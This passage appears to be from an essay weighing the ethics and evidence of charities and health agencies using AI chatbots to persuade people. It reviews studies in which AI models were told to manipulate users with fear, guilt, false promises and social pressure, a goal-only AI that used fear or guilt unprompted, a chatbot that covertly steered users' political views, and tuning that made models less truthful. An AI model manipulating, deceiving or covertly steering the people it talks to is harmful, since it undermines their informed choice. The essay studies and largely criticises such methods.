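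### Is it less suspect to move people who already agree?

There is a good case for treating mobilization more leniently. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. A woman who has long wanted better lives for farm pigs may already be inclined to sign a petition about them. If she thinks she ought to sign but keeps putting it off, her desires already fall short of Noggle's ideal, and an AI that gets her to sign brings them closer to it. Her signature also gives politicians accurate information about her views.

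But supporting a cause isn't the same as deciding to act on it. People who signed in the experiments had to agree to receive emails from the organization, and a supporter might reasonably not want them. The gap is wider for donations, since almost everyone thinks hungry children should have food, but many people have good reasons not to give to a particular charity this week.

Supporters may also be easier to manipulate. Someone who opposes a petition is likely to look for mistakes in what the chatbot tells her, while a supporter may accept a false or exaggerated claim because it fits what she already believes.

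The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He is probably right to, but helping her without manipulation would have been better. Mobilizing people can likewise be less wrong when it helps them do what they have already decided to do. But the petition supporters, unlike the woman, had only expressed an opinion. A campaign can find out whether people have made a decision by asking if they want to sign before it tries to get them to.

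In the experiment, the most effective way to change attitudes was to give people facts about the issue, which is also the easiest strategy to defend. Changing people's minds therefore isn't necessarily more manipulative than mobilizing them. Strategies that taught people more didn't win more signatures, so a group that adjusts its chatbot to collect as many signatures as possible has little incentive to make it informative, even if the chatbot speaks only to supporters.

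### Six appeals for the same charity

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same appeals. Suppose a charity treats severely malnourished children during a drought, and its chatbot has told a woman that it is an AI raising money. She has agreed, in reply to its questions, that no child should starve and that people who can help should. She hasn't decided whether to give. The table shows a one-line appeal for each of six strategies, what the four accounts imply about it, and what could change the verdict.

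| Strategy and appeal | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden? | Does it cause a faulty mental state? | Is it indifferent to reasons? | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotional activation:** "Imagine your child too weak to cry. Parents at our clinic face that tonight." | No, unless distress stops her thinking | No, the emotional appeal is obvious | Only if the scene is invented or untypical | No, if the aim is to show what hunger is like | Truth |
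| **Implementation intentions:** "When you get paid on Friday, will you open this page and give $40?" | Partly, since it skips the question of whether to give | Perhaps, since it looks like a practical question | Yes, if it makes her feel she has already decided | Yes, taken alone, since it offers no reason | Relevance: has she decided to give? |
| **Identity labeling:** "You're someone who acts on her beliefs, and people like you give." | Yes, it replaces the children with her self-image | Perhaps, since flattery can pass for an observation | Yes, since the chatbot hardly knows her | Yes | Truth and relevance |
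| **Commitment escalation:** "You've agreed that people who can help should, so will you pledge $40 now?" | Yes, if she gives only to seem consistent | Yes, if she didn't know what the questions were for | Yes, if she thinks her answers commit her to this gift | Yes, if the questions were only there to trap her | Relevance and disclosure |
| **Anticipated regret:** "How will you feel if our clinic closes and you did nothing?" | No, since likely regret is worth considering | No, the appeal to regret is obvious | Yes, unless closure is a real risk and her gift could matter | Probably, since facts about the clinic would tell her more | Truth |
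| **Impact information:** "$40 pays for one child's full course of treatment." | No | No | No, if the charity will use her $40 that way | No, if the aim is to inform her | Truth |

The impact information is acceptable on all four accounts if it is true and the charity wants the woman to know it. It is less innocent if the charity pays for treatment from a government grant and spends donations on something else, because the figure would then give her a false belief about what her money does.

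Identity labeling looks bad on most of the accounts. It would be better if the woman had given every year for a decade and the chatbot reminded her of that. The reminder would be true, but she still wouldn't learn from it why the children need money this year.

Commitment escalation is more complicated because it resembles an honest argument. Singer also moves from a principle most readers accept to a demand many of them don't expect, but his readers can see each step and look for mistakes. The woman answered some friendly questions without knowing that the chatbot would use her answers to make refusing awkward. Her answers give her a reason to help someone, but they don't commit her to a $40 pledge to this charity now. If the chatbot had said at the start that it wanted to argue from her values to a donation, and then let her question each step, its approach would have been much closer to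 Singer's.

Whether the emotional appeal and the appeal to regret are manipulative depends mainly on the facts. A mother's fear for her starving child is what the charity exists to relieve, so a donor who never imagines it may understand the situation less well. But if the charity has enough money to keep the clinic open for two years, the woman is imagining regret over a closure that is unlikely to happen. Even if closure is likely, $40 probably won't prevent it, and the chatbot shouldn't suggest that the clinic's survival depends on her.

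The accounts differ most on implementation intentions, where the chatbot asks the woman when she will give. The appeal contains no false statement and doesn't play on strong emotion, and planning produced more signatures than any other single strategy. The question would be helpful if she had decided to give and was afraid of forgetting, but the chatbot is asking it before she has agreed to give.

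Klenk's account seems too harsh here if we apply it to each sentence separately. A friend who helps you plan a visit to the dentist gives you no new reason to go, but he isn't manipulating you. It makes more sense to apply the account to the whole conversation. A chatbot considers a potential donor's reasons when it explains what the clinic does, asks whether she wants to give, and offers to help her plan only if she says yes.

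### Tests that don't depend on one definition

Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. We can instead identify the feature of an influence that makes people suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem. Several tests remain useful even though accounts of manipulation disagree, but none is enough by itself.

The charity should check whether what it says is true and whether it has left out anything that would matter to the donor's decision, such as high overheads. It can ask what a donor would be annoyed to learn afterwards.

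The emotion should fit the facts, in both kind and strength. Sadness about a starving child fits, but the teacher's guilt about her pupil does not, because it concerns someone else. Even an appropriate emotion can be excessive. A pensioner who can't spare $40 may feel sorry for the children, but a chatbot should not make her feel responsible for their deaths.

A persuasive chatbot should be easy to refuse. The philosophers Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but agrees because he wants a better relationship with the doctor. A chatbot that tells a donor it is disappointed puts her in a similar position. She should be able to say no once, without giving a reason, and have the chatbot stop asking. Nagging fails this test even when it involves no secrecy or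 false belief.

The method should also pass the more demanding version of the publicity test. A chatbot can tell someone that making a plan may help them remember, and the plan can still be useful. It would have more trouble telling them that it asked about their values to make it harder for them to refuse.

Finally, the charity should ask whether the chatbot would stop using an appeal that no longer gave the person a good reason. For example, testers could tell the chatbot that the clinic has all the money it needs this month and see whether it still calls the situation urgent. They can do this without deciding whether software has intentions. A chatbot that keeps making the appeal is indifferent to the facts, even if what it says usually happens to be true.

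### Cases these tests leave undecided

One difficult case is a chatbot that tells each donor the true, relevant fact most likely to move her. Noggle's account seems to allow this, as long as no donor comes away with a mistaken view of the charity. Klenk's account rules it out if the chatbot chose the facts only for their effect, but a transcript may not show whether it also chose them to help donors understand.

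Whether an emotion fits the facts can also depend on how much we owe strangers. A follower of Singer and someone who considers donations optional could agree on every fact and on what manipulation is, but still disagree about how guilty a donor should feel.

The most effective strategy in the petition experiment is the hardest to judge, because the AI could choose among all the others during the conversation. It might tell a woman a true story about a family, ask what kind of person she wants to be, and then help her plan when to sign. Each message could pass the tests on its own even if the whole conversation made it very hard for her to say no. A reviewer would have to read the whole exchange and might still be unsure. The combined strategy raised the signing rate by only 2.5 points more than planning alone, so a campaign that couldn't tell whether such conversations were manipulative would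 lose little by avoiding them.

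## How much good AI persuasion does, and whether honest methods do as well

A campaign that avoids falsehood, pressure and secrecy may collect fewer signatures or donations. The case for letting good causes use these methods depends on how large that loss is. In experiments, researchers have measured what AI persuasion achieves for several good causes, but they know less about how much of the gain depends on these methods.

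### What a conversation raises

In the last of their four studies of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The 2,888 participants exchanged text messages with the AI or a canvasser about the charity, typically for ten minutes, or with an AI about a neutral topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

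Compared with the neutral conversations, AI raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Since the bonus was £1, each point is worth a penny per person. Over 10,000 conversations, the extra money would be:

- AI: 10,000 × £0.213 = £2,130
- Canvassers: 10,000 × £0.066 = £660

The AI would therefore bring in £1,470 more than the canvassers, or between £1,130 and £1,810 more if we allow for chance.

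These are small sums for 10,000 conversations, partly because nobody could give more than £1. AppcoUK's actual donors gave about £36.50 on average. But we can't scale the results up to gifts of that size, because someone who gives away half of a £1 bonus may not give away half of £100 she has saved. So the experiment is better evidence that AI can beat canvassers than of how much a charity would raise.

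A charity would also have to get people to talk. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost £2 and raised 21 pence. If a charity texted 10,000 people and one in 50 had a full conversation, those 200 conversations would raise £42.60 at the same rate. That might still be worth doing, since AI conversations are cheap. Typing to strangers may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport may matter more in speech or in person.

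About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 bonus and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation on giving, whether it had been with AI or a canvasser. This matters little for a one-off appeal, since Save the Children keeps the first donation, but it matters more for a charity that hopes to gain regular supporters. The researchers also found no sign that talking to the AI had made people less generous toward the charity.

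The AI won with a strategy that is easy to defend if the facts are true. But participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including leading them toward a commitment and helping them plan when to give. They may just have felt generally convinced, or the AI may have used more than facts. Hackenburg and colleagues report accuracy results only from their studies of political attitudes, so we don't know how truthful the AI was about Save the Children. Their result undermines the idea that a charity needs manipulation to beat professional fundraisers. But they didn't test an AI that was free to manipulate people, so we don't know whether one would have raised more.

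### Written appeals

AI seems to add much less to written appeals. Caffier and colleagues showed each participant six short social media posts for cancer research charities, and let them keep a $0.10 bonus or divide it among the charities. In the first experiment, the average AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for posts by people with training in behavioral science. In the second, AI-written posts received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for posts by members of the public who were competing for $10 prizes. At those rates, an AI-written post seen by 10,000 people would raise $15 more than one by the trained writers and $28 more than one by the members of the public.

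Professional fundraisers might have done better than these writers. The posts also competed for the same ten cents, so some of the extra money for one charity may have come from another. The experiments therefore don't show that AI-written posts would increase what people give in total.

Both the AI and the human writers had instructions to avoid false claims, so AI's small advantage didn't require permission to lie. It didn't depend much on personal data either. In the first experiment, tailoring posts to people's age, sex, politics and religiosity did not significantly increase donations. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than correctly tailored ones. A charity that doesn't profile its donors therefore gives up a small, uncertain gain and avoids the risk of tailoring posts to the wrong kind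 of person.

### Two trials of vaccination chatbots

A health agency can compare a chatbot with the leaflets it already has. Sehgal and colleagues did this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not received the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. Some read official public health material, some talked to a chatbot for at least three minutes, and others received no message. The chatbots were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One used its usual style of paragraphs and bullet points, and the other kept to three sentences per message.

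The table shows how much higher parents who received a message rated their likelihood of vaccinating than parents who received none. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Method | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | 13.5 points | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 points | 3.3 points* | 3.7 points* |
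| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points* |

Only the leaflet had a clear effect after 45 days. But by then the differences between the leaflet and the chatbots were small enough to be due to chance, so this doesn't show that the leaflet's effect lasts longer. The chatbots had no visible advantage, even though they could answer questions and knew what worried each parent.

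None of the methods clearly increased the number of children whose parents reported vaccinating them. Only 82 children in the whole trial had received the vaccine within 45 days, so the trial could have missed a real increase. Parents may also need longer than that to arrange an appointment.

About 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot also dropped out after starting the session, without giving a final rating, compared with about 3% of those assigned to the leaflet. The parents were being paid, so more might give up in ordinary use, though those who seek out a chatbot because they have questions may be more patient with it.

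A Chinese trial looks much more encouraging. Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Parents in half the classes were given access to a chatbot for two weeks, while the other half received the usual local promotion of the vaccine. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group, a difference of 53 parents per 1,000. Most of these parents had only made a booking. In the chatbot group, 1.3% had daughters who had received the vaccine, compared with 0.1% in the other group.

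Sehgal and colleagues gave the comparison parents a good leaflet and made sure they spent time on it, while the comparison parents in the Chinese trial got nothing new. Sehgal and colleagues also mention an American trial in which a chatbot beat an official brochure, but parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured their intentions in the same session.

The parents differed too. In the Chinese chatbot group, 74% were already willing to vaccinate their daughters before the trial. Their willingness didn't rise relative to the other group, but 49.1% of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the other group. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents take the next step, which is mobilization in the sense used here. Sehgal and colleagues were mostly trying to persuade parents who didn't expect to vaccinate.

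Longer conversations don't explain the difference, since the typical Chinese parent logged in once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. But parents could use the chatbot whenever they liked and received regular reminders about it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have increased interest in the vaccine. If so, an agency could get part of the benefit from an ordinary text message.

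Nothing in either trial suggests that an agency needs to frighten or shame parents. The Chinese parents asked 16,950 questions, most often about safety and side effects, and their knowledge of HPV and ability to recognize rumors improved. In an exploratory analysis, Sehgal and colleagues found that intentions to vaccinate were higher where the chatbot referred to trusted experts or protecting other people, and lower where it was more personal and empathetic. The chatbot may have been more empathetic with parents who were already reluctant, so this doesn't show that empathy puts people off. An agency that wants more vaccinations would do better to start with reminders, good answers and easier booking than with the mother's fear of other parents' disapproval.

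### Whether falsehood adds anything

The evidence suggests that people usually can't spot false claims, so a dishonest charity may not lose donations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in their studies of political attitudes. The number of checkable claims the persuaders made accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they changed people's minds, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

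If true and false claims persuade about equally well, a charity that replaces its false claims with the same number of true ones should be just as persuasive. Honesty makes the charity less persuasive only if the charity runs out of true and relevant things to say. Save the Children has decades of work to describe, but a new charity with no evidence that its program works might run out quickly, although donors then have less reason to give to it.

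A charity may also end up with a dishonest chatbot by accident. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce accuracy. A fundraiser who keeps adjusting a chatbot to raise more money could therefore make it less truthful without telling it to lie. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, though, because a model that tries to supply as many facts as possible may simply make more mistakes.

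The most useful test of whether honest methods persuade as well as dishonest ones comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In three of the four experiments, the researchers used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

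| Version of the AI | False claims when arguing against | Fall in belief | False claims when arguing for | Rise in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 11.8% | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 13.6 points |
| Standard safeguards, free to lie | 4.5% | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 4.0% | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.6 points |

The instruction to be truthful cut the AI's success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it had to use accurate facts. The AI remained about as good at arguing against the theories, but the standard version rarely lied when it did this, so the instruction changed little. The version without safeguards is a better test of whether lying helps. Almost three times as many of its claims against the theories were false, and it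 was no more persuasive.

The three experiments used separate samples, and the AI's false claims may not have been the most persuasive ones available. We also have far more evidence about the moon landing than about what a $40 donation to a particular clinic achieves. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if having to be truthful mainly handicaps people whose case is false, which would make it less of a handicap for a charity with a sound case.

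Telling an AI to be truthful doesn't make it fair. An AI given that instruction still moved people toward false theories, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A charity's chatbot could do the same by describing the charity's most successful project without mentioning that most of the money goes elsewhere. Honest persuasion, as defined in this debate, requires more than accurate sentences, and none of these experiments measured what a charity would lose by also volunteering its weaknesses.

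Deception can also backfire when it is exposed. After the AI without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and another AI corrected its false claims. Participants' belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Part of this fall must come from hearing good arguments against the theory, rather than from resentment at being misled. Most donors never get such a correction, but a health agency that exaggerates a vaccine's benefits has many critics who would gladly provide one.

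### Whether manipulation works better

A charity can manipulate people without saying anything false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that compared an AI told to manipulate people with one given only a goal. The studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

In some conversations, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt, false promises and social pressure. In others, they gave it only a hidden goal, such as getting the person to support a policy, and told it not to deceive her or invent information. A third group of participants read cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to an AI. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health.

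In the public policy studies, 30.3% of replies from the AI given manipulative instructions contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal. Both AIs did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but there was no clear difference between the two AIs. Neither clearly increased donations to a civic organization compared with the cards.

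Manipulation worked slightly better in the investment studies. The AI instructed to manipulate people was better at strengthening views they already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to invest real money.

In the health studies, participants chose between two supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. One worked better but had more side effects. AI was less effective here than in the other areas, and the AI with only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Among people who initially preferred the other supplement, the AI with manipulative instructions changed more minds than either the cards or the AI with only a goal. But there were no clear differences in whether people agreed to consult a health adviser or gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement.

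A health agency could cite that result as evidence that honest methods sometimes fall short. But it is weak evidence about vaccines, because the researchers invented the supplements. An AI that isn't allowed to make things up can say little about a product that doesn't exist, while an agency promoting the HPV vaccine has years of evidence to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that the AI's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick too closely to its instructions, and participants found it more repetitive on those topics.

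The researchers also compared manipulative tactics. Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs and behavior, while attacks on opponents and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These patterns may not reflect the tactics' effects, because the AI may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. The results give fundraisers no good reason to think that guilt works, but they don't show that it backfires.

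The AI given only a goal didn't disclose it and sometimes used fear or guilt without being told to, so these tests don't compare manipulation with full honesty. A fully honest AI might have done worse. But if manipulation were as valuable as its defenders suppose, we would expect an AI that used three times as much of it to do noticeably better, and in most of these tests it didn't.

### Whether persuasion has to be hidden

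An experiment on political views suggests that visible persuasion can work very well, although secrecy might help because people resist influence they can see. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks.

For eight weeks, one version of the chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

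Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's opinions normally differ. In a vote among the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and open persuasion by 21 points.

The open chatbot may have been more persuasive simply because it had more chance to argue for basic income, so the result doesn't show that openness makes persuasion ten times as effective. The hidden chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the subject come up. When it did come up, the hidden chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would have to give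 two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them what the chatbot was trying to do.

But the experiment is evidence against the idea that persuasion fails once people notice it. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more biased and intent on persuading them than a neutral one, and they still changed their minds. Users of the hidden version noticed some bias and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A health agency that slipped vaccine messages into a general health assistant might therefore persuade very few people and lose some who would have come back with questions.

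There is less evidence about explicitly telling people that they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues say that research has not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. But they didn't tell participants in their own experiments whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so a label might have changed how much people gave to Save the Children. Research cited by Velez and colleagues suggests that a chatbot becomes less persuasive if people think it is politically biased. A charity may therefore lose little persuasive power by disclosing that its chatbot is an AI, but more if it has a reputation for taking sides. Asking permission first may not make an appeal much less effective either, judging by the consent experiment with donation nudges.

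None of this research tests the stricter version of the publicity test, which would also require a chatbot to explain its method. A charity would probably lose little if its chatbot told a widow that it is an AI raising money. But she might not donate if the chatbot also told her that it mentioned her late husband because widows who think about their husbands give more.

### What a good cause gives up by staying honest

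The permissive argument holds only if manipulation does substantially more good than the best honest alternative, which has not yet been shown. It looks doubtful for outright lies in support of a well-founded cause, since making more false claims brought no visible gain for the AI that argued against conspiracy theories. The Save the Children experiment also shows that an AI told to explain what donations achieve can raise three times as much as professional canvassers.

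The petition experiment is the best evidence that restraint makes persuasion less effective. A campaign that only explained what one signature achieves would get between 31 and 75 fewer signatures per 1,000 conversations than one that combined every strategy. It could recover some of those signatures by helping people plan once they have said they want to sign.

Defenders of manipulation can point out that small losses add up. Suppose a manipulative chatbot would have raised 20% more for Save the Children than the AI in the experiment did. Over 10,000 conversations, that would be an extra £426, or about 4 pence from each person. Over 10 million, it would be £426,000, which could help a lot of children but would mean manipulating 10 million people. A vaccination campaign might have a stronger case for manipulation, because even a few extra vaccinations in every 1,000 conversations could prevent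 some cancers.

The studies' failure to find an advantage doesn't rule out gains of this size. An experiment as large as the Save the Children one might well miss a difference of 4 pence, and most of the studies measured opinions or very small gifts from people who were paid to take part.

But the charity wants permission to manipulate people, so it should have to show that it needs to. It could have the same AI ask similar people to support the same cause, honestly and openly in half the conversations and with the disputed method in the other half. It would then have to count completed gifts or vaccinations instead of intentions, and check again months later. Fundraisers already compare versions of their appeals like this. A trial of manipulation would also manipulate people, though, and the charity would owe them an explanation afterwards. Until someone has such evidence, a charity can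 only guess that it must manipulate donors to save lives.

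## What it costs donors, other charities and public trust

The experiments on AI persuasion mostly counted signatures, gifts and vaccinations. A charity that judges its appeals only by their consequences also has to count the harm they do to other people. Refusing a request can be unpleasant, another charity may lose the money, and donors who find out how a chatbot persuaded them may trust the next appeal less.

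### The cost of saying no

Economists have measured how much people dislike refusing a fundraiser by giving them a chance to avoid one. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) report sending fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago, on behalf of either a popular local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, announcing the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if they didn't want a visit.

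A warning made people less likely to answer the door, although it should have had the opposite effect if people enjoy giving. Without a warning, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that figure by 9%, and the flyer with a box by 23%. The plain flyer had no clear effect on how many households gave, but the version with a box cut the number by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. People who wanted to help but disliked visitors could have given by mail or online, but only one household in the experiment did.

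DellaVigna and colleagues used these choices to estimate how unpleasant it is to refuse a fundraiser. In their model, a person weighs the money she would keep against the satisfaction of helping and the discomfort of disappointing the fundraiser. The discomfort is greatest if she gives nothing, falls steadily with each dollar, and disappears at $10. To measure it in dollars, they offered other households up to $10 to answer surveys and observed how much the money changed who came to the door. They estimate that refusing the hospital felt as bad as losing $3.75, compared with $1.44 for the unfamiliar charity. Someone who gave the hospital $4 would still feel $2.25 worth of discomfort for not giving more. About half of the donors would have preferred not to meet the fundraiser.

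The table shows the estimates for the hospital, averaged over every household the fundraisers visited, including those where nobody answered.

| How the fundraiser arrived | Effect on the household | Money raised | Money left after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warning | −$1.10 | $0.72 | $0.24 |
| After a flyer | −$0.95 | $0.86 | $0.25 |
| After a flyer with a box to refuse | −$0.56 | $0.81 | $0.29 |

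The hospital made money from unannounced visits, but the average household ended up worse off, after counting both what donors gave and the pleasure they took in giving. So an unannounced visit does more good than harm only if the hospital does at least $4.50 worth of good with each dollar it has left, compared with about $1.90 for a visit with the box.

These figures depend on the model, and other reasonable assumptions put the household's loss from an unannounced visit between $0.70 and $1.33. The estimate that flyers raise more money also relies on generous people making sure they are home. Larger gifts did rise slightly when people could tick the box, but that could have been chance. Still, the box seems to have spared people much of the discomfort without costing the hospital much. A chatbot could offer the same choice by asking in its first message whether someone wants to talk.

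AI could also sustain campaigns that would otherwise fail. The unfamiliar charity raised 33 cents per household and spent more than that on wages, so it had a good reason to stop. If a chatbot raised the same amount for a few cents per household, the charity would have a good reason to continue, even if the people it contacted disliked refusing just as much. More of each gift would reach beneficiaries, but wages would no longer limit how many people the charity asks.

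DellaVigna and colleagues expect social pressure to matter about as much in telephone appeals as in door-to-door ones, and less in letters. The pressure from a chatbot probably falls in between, since it can respond to a refusal but isn't physically present.

### Requests that are easier to escape

People seem to suffer much less from a request they can walk away from. In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. Some kept silent, while others looked at shoppers and said "please give today". Speaking raised donations by 69%, but it also led between a quarter and a third of shoppers to use another entrance when they could. Hardly anyone avoided the silent bell ringers. Most of the shoppers who went another way probably wouldn't have given, so they were avoiding having to say no.

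Andreoni and colleagues compare these shoppers to someone who stays away from chocolate cake because she knows she would eat it, and don't conclude that they were selfish. A person who is easily moved by others' suffering may avoid a fundraiser because she knows she would give more than she had planned. She might enjoy giving and still wish nobody had asked, so avoidance is weaker evidence that giving leaves people worse off.

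Walking the extra 70 feet or so to the other entrance took roughly 8 cents' worth of a shopper's time. Andreoni and colleagues therefore estimated the typical cost of refusing at a few cents. By their calculation, the campaign did more good than harm if each donated dollar was worth at least 63 cents to its recipients, although they consider the overall effect an open question. They also overlooked a side door that shoppers were using, which made avoidance harder to measure. Trachtman and other researchers found the same avoidance at a supermarket in Alaska, except in extreme cold, when people used the nearest door.

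The gap between a few cents and $3.75 partly reflects different methods, but a real difference is also plausible, because a shopper passes the bell ringer in seconds, while a fundraiser on the doorstep waits for an answer. A chatbot that stops at the first "no" is more like the bell ringer. One that replies to every refusal makes refusing harder for everyone it contacts, including the many who will never give.

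### Donors who leave

Email is even easier to ignore, but charities can send far more of it. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment in which the Danish charity DanChurchAid emailed 17,391 past donors. The charity sent half of them a reminder a week later if they had neither given nor unsubscribed.

In the group that got reminders, 46 people gave and 318 unsubscribed, compared with 30 and 186 in the other group. The charity therefore lost about eight extra subscribers for each extra donor it gained. The difference in donors could be due to chance, but the difference in unsubscribing almost certainly isn't.

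Damgaard and Gravert estimate that the charity still gained $0.18 per reminder after allowing for the future gifts it lost. They put the loss to each recipient who didn't give at the equivalent of $2.35 in annoyance, guilt and wasted time. That seems too high, because most people probably wouldn't pay $2.35 to avoid one email. The estimate also assumes that people decide whether to unsubscribe by weighing future annoyance against the chance to give, when many probably just delete the message. But even a tenth of that cost would be more than the charity gained. In the published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) conclude that ignoring these costs makes reminders look ten times as good for donors as they are.

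The charity can lose money too. In Aarhus University's *Reminder emails increase the number of donations, but…*, Damgaard warns that a charity whose mailing list keeps shrinking will raise less in the long run unless it finds new subscribers, larger gifts or other ways to reach people. A fundraiser who judges a chatbot by this month's donations would not see that loss.

Charities may lose little by asking less often. In another experiment, with about 43,500 donors, Damgaard and Gravert found that promising to send only one email in the next three months cut the unsubscribe rate from 0.49% to 0.30%. They found no sign that the promise reduced donations.

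### Whether the money is new

When a donor gives $20 to one charity instead of another, the world may be no better off. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) looked for this kind of diversion in the records of 107,559 British donors who kept special accounts for charitable giving. The records covered five years of dated gifts to more than 80,000 charities. During those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

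Over the 20 weeks after an appeal, donations to the committee and its members were about 70% above normal, and total giving was almost 7% above normal. Donations to other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks and then fell below normal, so they hardly changed over the whole period. If all the disaster money had come from these other charities, donations to them would have dropped by about 4.5%. Donors seem to have given to their usual charities earlier than planned, without giving them less. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) confirm in the published version that donations to the appeal charities didn't fall later to make up for the increase.

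This is good news for fundraisers, but health charities received 5% less over the 20 weeks. The donors were also unusually generous, with more than half in the top tenth of British donors. People with less to spare may be more likely to cut their giving to one charity to give to another. The accounts held money that could only go to charity, so some of the extra giving may have come from funds that donors had already set aside, although Scharf and colleagues found no sign of a later drop in giving.

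AI appeals probably wouldn't bring in as much new money as disaster appeals. Disaster appeals publicize a sudden need, with help from national television, and happen about once a year. A chatbot that messages people weekly would usually have no new disaster to publicize. Annual telethons also increased total giving without a sudden disaster, but they too are rare and well publicized.

Scharf and colleagues conclude from their model that the satisfaction of giving to one charity can partly replace that of giving to another. Other charities did not lose donations after the disaster appeals because donors gave more in total. An appeal that persuades people without making them more generous overall would be more likely to take money from other causes.

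How much good an AI appeal does overall depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Let *b* be the good that a dollar does at the charity using AI, *c* the good it does at the charities that lose money, and *d* the share of each gift that would otherwise have gone to them. Each dollar raised then does *b* − *dc* of good. If half the money would have gone to other charities and they are equally effective, the appeal does half as much good as it seems to. If they are three times as effective, it does more harm than good.

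We can't estimate *d* from the AI donation experiments. In the Save the Children experiment, participants could give their bonus to that charity or keep it, so no other charity could lose anything.

Those experiments also measured the gain to one organization, which may be much larger than the gain to each if all of them used the same AI. Suppose ten charities ask the same people for money and receive $1,000 each. One of them starts using a chatbot, and its income rises to $2,000. Half of the increase is new money, and half comes from the other nine. Those nine then get the same chatbot, so donors hear from ten chatbots instead of one. If donors will give $11,000 in total, each charity receives $1,100, and the first one's gain shrinks from $1,000 to $100.

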